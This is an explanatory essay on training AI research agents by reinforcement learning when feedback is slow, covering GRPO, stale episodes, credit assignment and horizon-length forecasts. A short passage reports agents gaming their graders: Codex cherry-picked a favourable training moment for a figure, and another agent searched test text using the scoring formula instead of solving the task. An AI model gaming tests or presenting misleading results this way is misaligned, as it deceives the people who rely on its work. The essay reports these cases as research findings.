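# Training research agents when feedback arrives only after weeks or months

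## How research agents are trained and what a late result changes

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes the choices behind a high score more likely. AI companies use this method to turn language models into agents, which run commands, search the web and read the results in a loop until they finish a task. In a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain call the practice environments for this training central to how the leading laboratories train their models. They cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on such environments in the following year.

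Most practice tasks for research agents return a score within minutes or hours. A research project may need weeks of experiments, and months more may pass before anyone knows whether the result held up. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some regard slow feedback as a basic obstacle to training good research agents. Others expect skill from short tasks to carry over to long ones, want to reward early signs of success, or hope agents can learn more from each long attempt. These proposals address different parts of the problem, and distinguishing those parts requires some understanding of how training works.

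### One training step, with numbers

An episode, or rollout, is one complete attempt at a task, from the first action to the final score, which is called the reward. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing its next action, and it is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training requires a task and a dependable way to grade the outcome, but no expert demonstration. In *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) say the reward should be stable, objective and take few resources to compute. Most of the difficulty in training agents to do research arises because the reward fails one of these conditions.

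Most models with public weights train with some variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), according to the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis. The current model makes several attempts at the same task, and a grader gives each one a reward. Training then computes each attempt's advantage, meaning how much better or worse it did than the group. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, write the formula as

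A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε)

where r_i is the reward of attempt i, std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The update raises the probability of every choice in an attempt with a positive advantage and lowers it for an attempt with a negative one.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts, earning 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If one attempt succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125, so before scaling the success has an advantage of +0.875 and each failure has −0.125. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.33, gives +2.65 and −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, however much work went into the attempts.

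| Outcome of eight attempts | Mean | Advantage of a success (scaled) | Advantage of a failure (scaled) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 failures | 0 | none occurred | 0 |
| 1 success | 0.125 | +0.875 (+2.65) | −0.125 (−0.38) |
| 4 successes | 0.5 | +0.5 (+1) | −0.5 (−1) |
| 8 successes | 1 | 0 | none occurred |

### Running time and waiting time

Running time and waiting time can both make a reward late. Running time is how long the agent's work and its experiments take. Waiting time is the further time until somebody knows whether the finished result held up or mattered.

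Some research tasks take a long time to run but can be graded as soon as they finish. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained an agent on contests from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. Training a model for a hard problem can take days, they note, but a program can grade its predictions immediately. In other research, the work itself is quick and most of the delay is in waiting for evidence. An agent could write a well-argued case for funding one line of research over another in an hour, but the evidence on whether it was right might take two years to arrive.

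Most empirical research involves both running time and waiting time. If an agent invents a new method for training language models, it might spend three weeks of computing on a test that shows a small gain. Those three weeks are running time. It may take another six months of waiting to find out whether the gain holds up on larger models or when another group tries the method. A smaller test or faster chips would shorten only the running time, while a good early forecast of whether the gain will hold up would shorten only the waiting time. Running time keeps machines busy, whereas the agent can start other projects during waiting time. The next update is still delayed by the sum of the two.

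### Delay, measured on a real training run

Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, trained Faraday, an agent that reproduces figures from published papers. Each update used 80 episodes, eight attempts at each of 10 tasks, and the final version of the agent came after 659 updates, or about 52,700 episodes. Episodes were limited to 30 minutes through update 382 and to one hour after that. If each update had waited for its own batch to start and finish, the episodes would have taken up to about 470 hours, just under 20 days.

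Now give each episode three months, running and waiting time together, and change nothing else. The 659 updates in series take about 165 years.

That figure already assumes that the 80 episodes in each batch run in parallel. Run one after another, the 52,700 episodes would take about 13,000 years, 80 times as long. More machines cannot shorten training much further, because each update needs attempts by a model that has already learned from the previous update, so five years of training would allow 20 updates.

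Making each of those 20 updates much larger would probably help only up to a point. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, tested the trade-off between larger updates and more updates on maths and similar problems with quick feedback, using about 120,000 hours of computing on H200 chips. They split the total number of episodes into problems per batch, attempts per problem, and successive updates. As total computing increased, the best number of attempts per problem rose and then levelled off. In one set of runs, 2,048 attempts worked no better than 512. They conclude that parallel and sequential computing are not interchangeable, and that a run needs enough successive updates to do well. Their models could retry a problem within minutes, so the experiments do not show how far larger updates could make up for having fewer of them when updates are scarce.

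The 165-year figure shows how badly present recipes fit slow research and how large an improvement would have to be. It should not be taken as a forecast, because the 659 updates come from one recipe and one fairly small model, and a method that learned more from each episode would need fewer.

### Training on outdated episodes

Training runs usually avoid idle time by accepting episodes generated by older versions of the model. In synchronous training, the whole batch waits for its slowest episode. Asynchronous training removes this wait by having some machines generate episodes continuously while others update the model with whatever has finished. The drawback is staleness, or lag, meaning that the model has been updated several times by the time an episode reaches the trainer.

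If an update can use episodes that began k updates earlier, then k + 1 batches can run at once and updates can happen k + 1 times as often. Falck and colleagues capped the lag at three to six updates. With three-month episodes, that would shorten a 165-year run to about 41 years at a lag of three, or 24 years at a lag of six. Finishing in five years would require a lag of about 32.

Lag does harm because the update adjusts choices that an older model made, in situations that its earlier actions led to. The current model might no longer make those choices or reach those situations. Training methods partly correct for this by comparing the probabilities the two versions assign to each token (a word or piece of a word) and limiting the effect of tokens where the probabilities differ too much. This works while the versions are close. In one of the Faraday experiments, training collapsed after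 the researchers removed part of their recipe. Before the collapse, the gap between the version that generated episodes and the version in training had widened a hundredfold, which the researchers describe as a common precursor of collapse.

*DORA* (2026) reports almost no loss when lag is limited to three updates. Answers with a lag of one update passed less often than fresh ones, 55.6% against 58.9%, but the gap disappeared between problems of equal difficulty. Harder problems take longer to answer, so their answers lag more. This comparison measures the quality of the stale answers, which is a little different from how well a model learns from them.

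Song and colleagues went further, using plain GRPO without corrections for staleness on small Llama models. They varied how many updates passed before the copy of the model that generates episodes received new weights. The largest learning rate (the size of each adjustment) that kept training stable fell roughly in inverse proportion to that interval. Above this limit, reward could climb for a long time and then drop abruptly, so rising reward did not show that training was stable. If the same proportion held for research agents, asynchronous training would stop helping once a run reached the limit, because 33 times as many updates per year, each 33 times smaller, would produce about the same total change. Better corrections could move the limit, but none of these studies tested them on episodes lasting months.

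There is also evidence that old episodes stay useful for longer than this implies. In one experiment in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026), a model trained only on a fixed stock of answers, eight per maths problem. Taking 1,259 small-batch updates from that stock gave an average score of 44.2 on five maths tests, against 41.9 for 157 large-batch updates. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), average accuracy fell for every method tested as the number of updates per batch of episodes rose from 4 to 16. But those runs all had 1,600 updates in total, so the runs with more updates per batch also saw fewer fresh episodes. They show that fresher data is better for a given number of updates, while the fixed-stock experiment shows that more updates can help when the number of episodes is fixed. When an episode takes three months, episodes are the main constraint, so the fixed-stock experiment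 is probably the better guide. Even so, *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* finds that occasional fresh episodes remain important.

Asynchronous training favours actions that finish quickly, which matters more for research than for maths problems. Even if an agent is equally likely to choose a one-minute or a one-hour experiment, a machine running only the short ones returns 60 results in the time a machine running the long ones returns one. In a text-classification contest, Yang and colleagues found that their agent settled on a simple statistical model that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although slower solutions scored better. To correct for this, they multiply each update by the duration of the action that produced it, which cancels the advantage of speed.

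Discarding the stalest episodes can cause a similar bias. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that long attempts become the most stale, so this filter may bias training toward shorter and easier examples. In research, it would discard the slow experiments first.

Trainers sometimes want an agent to prefer speed. In *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Tian and Yang (2026) subtract a penalty from each action's reward, equal to the time the action takes multiplied by the reward the agent could expect per unit of time. This is sensible for running time, which ties up machines. If the same penalty were applied to waiting time, it would push an agent toward questions that resolve quickly, whether or not they were important.

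GRPO adds a further delay because it can't compute an attempt's advantage until every attempt in the group has a score. If a group consists of eight projects on the same question, the slowest delays the other seven. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) avoids this by making a single attempt per task, though it still has to wait for that attempt's result. It trains on episodes about four to eight updates old.

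### Few episodes and rare success

Delay matters more on hard tasks because a batch of attempts often contains nothing to learn from. If an agent succeeds once in a hundred attempts, a group of eight has about a 92% chance (0.99 to the eighth power) of containing no success and therefore producing no training signal. A laboratory can repeat hour-long episodes until some succeed, but when each episode takes three months, an update that teaches the model nothing uses up three months.

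Trainers normally choose tasks the model can already sometimes do. Yang and colleagues kept only the 12 of 75 contests in their benchmark for which the untrained model produced at least one valid solution in 128 tries. They say training could make no progress without this filtering. Filtering three-month projects the same way would be impractical, because a laboratory would have to try each one 128 times.

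In one theoretical model, rare rewards slowed learning more than late ones. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, solved a small mathematical model in which an agent makes a series of moves and earns most of its reward for ending close to a target. When the target was small compared with the agent's initial error, learning time grew exponentially with both that error and the number of dimensions in which the agent could miss. The number of moves before the reward made almost no difference to how long the agent took to learn to hit the target, though it added a later, comparatively short phase in which the agent straightened its path.

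A long chain of actions before the reward does not necessarily impair training severely by itself. But this result depends on two assumptions that don't hold for slow research. The model averages over a very large number of episodes per update, which removes the effect of luck, and it measures learning time in training rather than calendar time. The result is therefore evidence about delay in steps, not delay in months.

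### One number for thousands of actions

GRPO computes one advantage at the end of an episode and applies it to every token the agent produced. Working out which actions earned or lost the reward is the problem of credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites a software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns (a turn is one message or command and the reply to it) and 131,000 tokens per episode. One wrong command on turn 3 can make such an attempt fail, and the dozens of correct actions that follow then receive the same penalty as the mistake.

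Faraday's episodes in the later part of training averaged about 50 turns. At that pace, a three-month project would contain about 108,000 turns, though an agent that spent most of its time waiting for experiments would take fewer. If an agent loaded a mislabelled dataset on the third day, ran careful controls for eleven weeks, and the project failed because of the dataset, training would make the careful controls slightly less likely.

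This problem corrects itself over enough episodes, because careful controls appear more often in successes than in failures. That is why Vastola and Rajan could find long action sequences fairly harmless, and why the problem is worse with few episodes. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, reports the same pattern throughout the field, with a single final score becoming less informative as the number of steps grows.

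Long episodes are even harder to learn from when the agent is weak. Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, trained web-research agents with a limit of 75 tool-using turns. Early in training, the agent lost the right direction in many episodes and then took a long series of poor actions, which used up computing and contributed little to learning. A run allowed the full 75 turns from the start did no better early on than a run limited to 25, and then got worse.

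### Results that do not settle what the agent did well

When a maths problem has a known answer, reaching that answer is usually decent evidence of correct work. A research result is weaker evidence of how well the work was done. A well-designed experiment on a false hypothesis gives a negative result, so a reward for positive results punishes the agent that ran it. Falck and colleagues expect this problem if they enlarge their set of tasks, because some published findings do not replicate and an honest attempt to reproduce them will produce the "wrong" figure. They had mostly avoided the problem by choosing well-regarded, highly cited papers.

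A bad method can also produce results that look like success. In a comparison run on one of their tasks, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had to show that a neural network could learn a precise rhythm. Codex nudged the network toward the desired behaviour, then chose a favourable moment in training to show in its figure. A grader who saw only the figure might well have rewarded it. Yang and colleagues reported a more blatant case from a contest to find the phrase in a tweet that carries its sentiment. Their agent coded the contest's scoring formula and searched the test text for the best match, without using any machine learning.

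Luck can also mislead training, even when the results are honest. Suppose a sound method yields a positive result 60% of the time and a sloppy one 40%. If we pair one project of each kind, only the sound project succeeds in 36% of pairs, only the sloppy one succeeds in 16%, and the rest are ties. Almost a third of the pairs that aren't ties therefore push training toward the sloppy method. It takes about 48 pairs, or 96 projects, before the average difference is twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. That many projects are easy to run if each takes a minute, but they make up a sizeable research programme if each takes three months.

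GRPO's scaling step can magnify this noise. If two attempts score 0.51 and 0.49, dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if one had succeeded completely and the other had failed. The variant that Tai and colleagues use skips the division, so a gap of 0.02 gives advantages of only +0.02 and −0.02. This keeps small differences small, but it doesn't separate skill from luck when the difference is large.

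### Cost per episode

Estimates of the cost of a long episode vary widely. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (2025) assumes 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, which comes to $7.50 an episode, or $480 for 64 attempts at one task. Mechanize sells training tasks, and the high figure supports its case that buyers should pay for good ones. A 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that a long software-engineering episode costs $0.10 to $1. One commenter thought this was ten or a hundred times too low.

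In slow research, generating text may take less computing than running experiments. Each Faraday episode had one-seventh of an H200 chip for its experiments. If all 52,700 episodes had used their full time limits, their experiments would have taken about 5,300 chip-hours. If each episode occupied the same slice for three months, the total would be about 16 million chip-hours, more than a hundred times what Cheng and colleagues used for their entire study. And a seventh of a chip is very little for a three-month project. The total would be lower if episodes spent part of the three months waiting. An episode with one day of experiments and 89 days of waiting would need about a ninetieth of the computing, and its reward would still arrive after three months.

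## The case that slow feedback is itself the obstacle

The strongest argument for pessimism is that agents may have to learn which questions are worth asking the way scientists do, partly by seeing, years later, which of their own questions led to useful results. If so, and if they need anything like the tens of thousands of episodes that training uses today, the wait for each result will limit how fast they can be trained, whatever the budget.

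Slow feedback is itself the obstacle only if agents can't learn some important part of research without slow results, and if they still need many of those results when each one takes months. Theory and small experiments provide useful evidence about how many results agents need. It is much harder to determine what agents can learn without slow results, and estimates of how serious the obstacle is differ mostly because people disagree about this.

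### Effective horizon length

The best-known attempt to put a number on slow feedback comes from a forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that could make the economy grow about ten times as fast. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computing it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020. For models built like existing neural networks, she used the formula

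training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the amount of reading or thinking a person does in one second. P is the number of weights in the model, and K·P^α is the number of data points needed to train a model of that size. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience in one data point, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell which of two slightly different models is better.

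Cotra's central values were about 10^16 for F and 3 × 10^14 for P. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, which she uses in a worked example, training needs about 6.5 × 10^14 data points. If each one takes a subjective year (3.2 × 10^7 seconds), training takes about 2 × 10^38 operations. Her estimates allow a range of values for every term, so their medians differ somewhat from this product.

| Horizon | Median H | Median training FLOP |
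| --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 32 subjective seconds | about 10^31 |
| Medium | 8.8 subjective hours | about 3 × 10^34 |
| Long | 1 subjective year | about 10^38 |

The median horizons differ by a factor of about a million, which accounts for six of the seven powers of ten between the lowest and highest estimates. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and thought it could plausibly be anywhere from one second to several years.

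She argued for a long horizon because an AI scientist would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, and the standard methods for adjusting a network's weights are far less efficient. OpenAI's agent for the video game Dota 2 trained on 7,000 subjective years of play, whereas professional players train for a few years. Trainers would therefore probably have to select models for their ability to learn, as evolution did with animals. That selection took a generation per animal, usually months or years, so telling which of two models learns better might take a comparable amount of experience.

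Cotra treated this as a starting assumption and gave several reasons why the true horizon might be shorter. People can reward an action now because they expect it to help later, as adults do when they praise a child for doing homework. A strategy learned on small problems may also work on large ones. And some long-horizon skills may be simple enough to learn from few examples. The Dota 2 agent played at a high level with a horizon of about two minutes, in games lasting about 20, largely because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy. She also pointed out that an agent may need to act only at the start of an episode, while the consequences play out without it. This reduces the computing needed but not the calendar time.

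The size of these savings depends on how much of the learning has to happen at the longest timescales. In one of Cotra's simple models, a fraction q of the training data concerns skills that play out over one second. The same fraction of the remaining data concerns skills that play out over ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds, or about 32 years. If q is 0.8, the effective horizon of the whole problem is about 15 subjective minutes. If q is 0.2, it is about 4.4 subjective years, some 150,000 times longer. People who expect short tasks to be enough are in effect assuming that q is high. Cotra was very uncertain, and found that differing intuitions on this question explained much of the disagreement among the people she had talked to.

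Cotra expected that trainers would have to run a long-horizon model at thousands of steps per second, to fit years of subjective experience into hours of calendar time, and keep human interaction to a tiny share of the data. An agent can prove theorems or write a novel at that speed, but thinking faster won't make cells grow faster or another laboratory repeat an experiment sooner. For research that depends on the outside world, her formula leaves out the part of the delay that more computing can't shorten.

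However, the formula almost certainly overstates how many slow data points an agent needs now. Faraday, the paper-replicating agent, trained on about 52,700 episodes. It is far from a transformative model, but the gap between tens of thousands of episodes and the formula's hundreds of trillions is too large to ignore. Faraday started from a language model that had already learned a great deal from text, one token at a time, and only the last stage of its training used long episodes.

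### Whether a longer horizon needs more data

A later Epoch AI review, *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, examined the idea behind the formula, that a task's horizon predicts how much computing it takes to learn the task. It tentatively concluded that forecasters can't use the hypothesis in practice, even if it holds for the most direct kinds of training.

One difficulty is measuring the horizon of a task like research. Published estimates of how data needs grow with model size differ widely, and according to the review, several are probably wrong even though world-class teams produced them. If that relationship is hard to measure even in the most careful experiments, the horizon of research will be harder still.

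Estimating the horizon from the nature of the task instead tends to give too high a figure. Balancing a pole on one's hand gives feedback in under a second, while running a company gives it over months or years, so the two horizons could differ by a factor of up to 100 million. But a person learning to run a company gets much of the relevant feedback far sooner, as the review's author pointed out in reply to a reader. Trainers can exploit this with a curriculum of tasks that get harder as the agent improves, or by training on related tasks first. The author thought forecasters should perhaps lean toward shorter horizons, because researchers had already turned several long-horizon problems into short-horizon ones.

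This weakens the forecast more than it weakens the case that slow feedback is an obstacle. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* still says that models will probably need some training at longer horizons, and it suggests estimating the compute for each training phase separately. For slow research, even a small final phase could take up most of the calendar time.

In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) tested the effect of the horizon in a deliberately simple task. A small network labelled handwritten digits one at a time, earning 1 for each correct label and 0 for each wrong one. The reward came immediately, but the training method also credited it to earlier labels, which had nothing to do with it. The credit faded with distance at a rate set by a horizon h, which they varied from 1 to 256. A longer horizon therefore added noise,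 much as a final score does when it rewards or punishes every action in a project.

They derived an approximate formula for the variance of each update:

Σ + Π(h + 1/h − 2)

Σ is noise that belongs to the task itself, and Π is noise from crediting the wrong actions. At a horizon of h = 1, the bracket equals zero and only Σ remains. Increasing the batch size by the same factor as the variance cancels the increase in variance. The number of samples needed to reach a given level should therefore be close to a + b·h, where a is fixed and b·h grows in proportion to the horizon. The number of labels the network needed to reach 99% accuracy followed this pattern closely, although the fit was worse for short horizons and large networks.

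When the fixed part is large, lengthening a short horizon can have little effect on the number of samples needed. If a task with horizon h needs (100 + h) thousand samples, raising the horizon from 1 to 10 increases the need by 9%, while raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 makes it about nine times as large. Hilton and colleagues didn't know whether any realistic task has a fixed part small enough to ignore. If most tasks have a large one, multiplying the whole training requirement by the horizon, as Cotra did, overestimates the samples needed.

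But the experiment also left out much of what makes slow research hard. The network got a reward for every label, while a research project may get one only after months. Its choice of label also had no effect on which digit came next, so it had nothing to explore. Hilton and colleagues say that sparse or noisy rewards could further increase the amount of data needed. They also speculate that an agent's horizon may lengthen during training, as it masters the skills with quick feedback and only the slower ones remain. If that is right, smooth early progress on research tasks would be a poor guide to how hard the rest will be.

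*Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) proves a theorem that seems at first to remove the problem. Researchers had conjectured that the number of episodes reinforcement learning needs grows in proportion to some power of the horizon's length. The paper disproves this for one class of problems, in which rewards are never negative and add up to at most 1 per episode. A single pass-or-fail grade at the end meets these conditions. Under them, an agent can find a nearly optimal policy in a number of episodes that grows only with powers of the logarithm of the horizon. Going from a thousand steps to a million multiplies the paper's bound by less than eight.

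The proof uses an algorithm that reuses experience. Each time the agent takes an action in some situation, the algorithm stores what happened next. To test another policy, it strings the stored outcomes together into a simulated episode. It runs a real episode only if too many simulations would run out of data. The set of policies it must compare grows with the horizon, but the number of real episodes depends only on the logarithm of the set's size.

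The theorem requires a finite list of situations that the agent meets repeatedly. The bound grows with at least the fifth power of the number of situations and the fourth power of the number of actions. For a language model, a situation includes all the text so far. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are ten billion possible two-token texts, and the fifth power of ten billion is 10^50. A research agent practically never sees the same history twice, so the bound gives no usable number for it. The theorem does show that a long horizon alone isn't enough to make learning hard. This agrees with Vastola and Rajan's finding that a target's size mattered more than the number of moves before the reward.

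The theorem and the digit experiment seem to disagree because Wang and colleagues count episodes, while Hilton and colleagues count individual actions. If learning with a horizon of h takes a + b·h actions, it takes a/h + b stretches of h actions each, which falls toward b as h grows. So in both settings, a longer horizon leaves the number of complete attempts roughly stable or raises it slowly.

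If an agent needs 50,000 attempts to learn hour-long tasks and still needs 50,000 for three-month ones, the longer tasks are no harder to learn in the theorist's sense, which counts attempts, but each attempt takes about two thousand times as long. The pessimistic case therefore depends only on the number of results needed not falling as tasks get longer.

### How much one result can teach

Information theory gives a separate reason to expect slow learning. It measures, in bits, the most an agent can learn from a reward. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

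The philosopher Toby Ord makes the comparison in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text and gets feedback on every token. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A model that has already learned a lot can partly predict the next token, so it gets less information from seeing the actual one. Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

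A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, no matter how many tokens the agent generated. Ord notes that the first version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from a hard maths contest, which gives less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, he guesses that a 2025 agent generated about a million tokens, which gives less than one bit per million tokens. Pretraining would yield about three million bits from a million tokens.

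A training run like Faraday's would get at most 52,700 bits, or 6.6 kilobytes, from 52,700 pass-or-fail grades. At 3 bits per token, pretraining gets that much from about 17,600 tokens, roughly the length of a long magazine article. A laboratory that completed 20 batches of 80 three-month projects in five years would get at most 1,600 bits, as much as pretraining gets from about a page of text.

Even one bit per episode is a best case. Ord points out that the agent gets a full bit only when it succeeds half the time, because a result that it could have predicted tells it little. The standard formula for the average information in a pass-or-fail result is

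−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the pass rate. At 50% this equals 1 bit. At 1% it equals 0.08 bits. A success at that rate is a big surprise, worth 6.6 bits, but it happens only once in a hundred attempts, and each failure is worth about 0.014 bits. Showing the model the correct answer instead, as pretraining does, gives −log₂ p bits, which rises as the pass rate falls.

| Pass rate | Pass-or-fail reward, average bits | Seeing the correct answer, bits |
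| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10.0 |

At a 1% pass rate, an agent needs about 12 projects on average to get one bit of information, or three years of project time if each takes three months. If going from one success in 10,000 to one in 1,000 takes as much computing as going from one in 1,000 to one in 100, an agent that starts out poor at research will also spend most of its training at low pass rates, where each result provides the least information.

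These figures are upper limits on how much an agent can learn from a reward. As Ord says, the agent may learn less, and a training method with a higher limit won't necessarily lead to more learning. There are also several good replies to the argument as a whole.

The most direct reply is to use finer grades. A score from 0 to 10, with all eleven values equally likely, carries 3.5 bits instead of one. A 32-bit number could in theory carry 32, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. A factor of three or four barely changes the comparison with pretraining, but it could matter a lot to a laboratory with few results to learn from. But somebody has to decide reliably that one finished project deserves a 7 and another a 6. If they can only tell after two years, the finer grade carries more information but arrives no sooner.

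Bits also differ greatly in value. Much of what a model learns in pretraining is trivial, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, while whether the agent completed its task is nearly always worth knowing. Reinforcement learning clearly improved reasoning models far more than its tiny share of the information would suggest, so counting bits is a poor way to predict how much an agent will improve. I think this is the most serious weakness in the argument.

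Ord explains that success by arguing that reinforcement learning teaches a narrow skill deeply but does little for breadth. DeepMind's early game-playing agents became superhuman at single Atari games, yet training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. If he is right, a laboratory can still train agents to be excellent at the research tasks it chooses, but they would struggle with unfamiliar problems, which are a large part of research.

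A curriculum can also keep the pass rate near 50%, where each result is most informative. In games, an agent that plays against copies of itself stays near that rate automatically, because its opponent improves along with it. Slow research has no such opponent, and repeating months-long projects to find ones with the right pass rate is impractical. Shorter tasks make this screening practical, as with KLong, a method that trains on pieces of long tasks, but the agent then no longer learns from the slow result.

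Finally, information per token is the wrong measure for projects that consist mostly of waiting. A 10,000-token funding proposal that proves right or wrong after two years yields as much information per token as a maths answer of the same length. Information per month is more relevant to slow research. Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman: "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress." But that rate assumes that the agent learns only from the final grade. A month of work also produces error messages, measurements and failed experiments, and a method that learned from those could gain more than one bit a month.

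### Training directly on longer tasks

In June 2025, Nathan Lambert set out the practical case for and against training on tasks that take hours or days to give feedback, in *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, published in his newsletter Interconnects. Training at the time typically used 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer, and people were discussing these slower tasks as the next step, at 1 million to 100 million tokens per answer. Lambert was slightly pessimistic about that step.

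Simple methods give some reason for optimism, because they have worked before when people expected them to fail. Many researchers once thought that training models on maths and code would require grading each step of the reasoning, but grading only the final answer worked better. Simple methods could also work for longer tasks if they can spread one reward usefully over millions of tokens and cope with episodes generated by much older versions of the model. Reinforcement learning is also easier to distribute across several data centres than pretraining, because the machines that generate episodes exchange data with the trainer less often than pretraining machines do with each other.

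Lambert argued against training on such long tasks partly because they allow fewer attempts. Models usually see many similar maths problems several times, and robots often learn in simulators that run huge numbers of copies in parallel. This kind of repetition becomes harder to provide as tasks become harder and more realistic. In complex robotics, training a single system from start to finish with reinforcement learning is not the leading approach, and Lambert feared that research agents would run into the same difficulty. Sparse rewards also leave more room for overoptimization, because training can change many intermediate steps in ways that are hard to notice.

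Lambert also argued that training on tasks with rarer rewards was already not working, or that nobody knew how to set up rewards that would make a model meaningfully better at long tasks. His example was OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes long reports, using millions of tokens per query by his estimate. He inferred from OpenAI's short description that training had made the model more reliable at the individual tasks within a long search. On this reading, the model carried out long searches because it was prompted and left to run, and it was not trained on the whole process with a reward for the finished report.

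The available evidence counts against part of this reading. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), published four months before the essay, describes reinforcement learning on browsing tasks that included writing comprehensive reports. A reasoning model graded the responses against known answers for some tasks and against rubrics for open-ended ones. The title of Sequoia Capital's interview with the team, *OpenAI's Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, also points to training on whole tasks. In a comment on Interconnects, Lambert admitted not knowing exactly what the companies were doing.

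Deep Research is weak evidence that agents can learn from slow results, because the grader could score a report as soon as the agent finished it, without waiting to see whether its conclusions held up. Deep Research shows that a company could train an agent on long browsing tasks when the grade came quickly, but it doesn't address Lambert's doubts about feedback that takes hours or days to arrive.

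Since then, Faraday has learned from whole attempts at reproducing research, with episodes of up to an hour, so reinforcement learning now works at the short end of the range Lambert had in mind. Zhang's survey of credit assignment, which runs to July 2026, counts 31 methods designed wholly or partly for agents and 21 for reasoning alone. Of the 42 methods it examined in full, 32 addressed the lack of a reliable way to check intermediate steps. Researchers are working on the problem, but that count doesn't show how well the methods would do on projects lasting months.

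One of Zhang's theoretical results suggests why slow projects will remain difficult. To test fairly whether an action helped, a trainer can restore the exact situation that preceded it, try a different action, and run both versions to the end. Even an unlimited number of records of past episodes may not be enough. Suppose an agent always picks the action that matches some hidden fact, and always succeeds. The records can't show whether the other action would have done better or worse, because the agent never tried it in the same hidden situation. In a coding task, restoring the situation may take seconds. In a three-month project, testing one decision from the second week takes another eleven weeks, if the laboratory can recreate the situation at all.

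Taylor and Taylor (2026) say in *Scaling to Long Horizons* that their company, General Reasoning, which trains agents for long tasks, can normally tolerate a lag of up to eight model updates. If episodes took weeks, the model could go through more than eight updates before an episode finished, and training would have to stop and wait. They propose using a critic, a second model that estimates the final reward from an unfinished episode. Training could then continue without the result, but the model might learn from the critic's mistakes.

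The same talk includes an example of avoiding the wait. In KellyBench, a test built by General Reasoning, agents develop models for betting on a year of Premier League football. The matches are in the past, so the simulation can supply each result at once. All the leading models lost money on average in the results that Taylor and Taylor presented. Taylor and Taylor blame the industry's focus on coding and other procedural tasks, and a shortage of realistic long tasks, which suggests that better tasks could bring improvement even without faster feedback. Replaying the past only works where someone has already recorded the outcome, so it can't supply the result of a new experiment.

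A lag of eight allows nine batches of episodes to run at once. If an agent needed Faraday's 659 updates, and training stayed stable at that lag, training time would depend on episode length, including any waiting, as follows.

| Time until the reward | No overlap between batches | Lag of eight updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 1.8 years | 73 days |
| 1 week | 12.6 years | 1.4 years |
| 1 month | 55 years | 6.1 years |
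| 3 months | 165 years | 18 years |

On these assumptions, training with week-long feedback is slow but manageable, and somewhere between a week and a month the delay becomes too long for a company that releases several models a year. These results depend heavily on the number of updates, so the obstacle would shrink if agents could learn more from each batch. An agent that learned as much from 66 updates as Faraday did from 659 would need less than two years with three-month feedback.

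## The case for training on short tasks

Slow feedback would matter much less if agents could learn most research skills from tasks that take minutes or hours. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks this is largely true of AI research. He gave his reasons in an August 2026 debate with Dwarkesh Patel, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*.

### Greenblatt's argument and Patel's objection

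Much of AI research consists of, or closely resembles, small tasks that a computer can grade. A trainer could give an agent eight H100 chips and ask it to build the best small language model, image classifier or video generator it can. The trainer could also give the agent a promising idea and ask it to make the idea work. Each task can run in a container, a sealed software environment that a laboratory can copy as often as it likes. Greenblatt assumes that AI companies already train on some such tasks, and says they could keep making more.

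He thinks AI research suits this training even better than maths in some ways. A mathematician often can't tell whether a proof is close, but a researcher trying to make a training run twice as fast can measure each step toward that goal. Improvements in machine learning also tend to add up, so an agent can make a lot of progress through many small ones. This partial progress gives training a signal even when no attempt reaches the goal.

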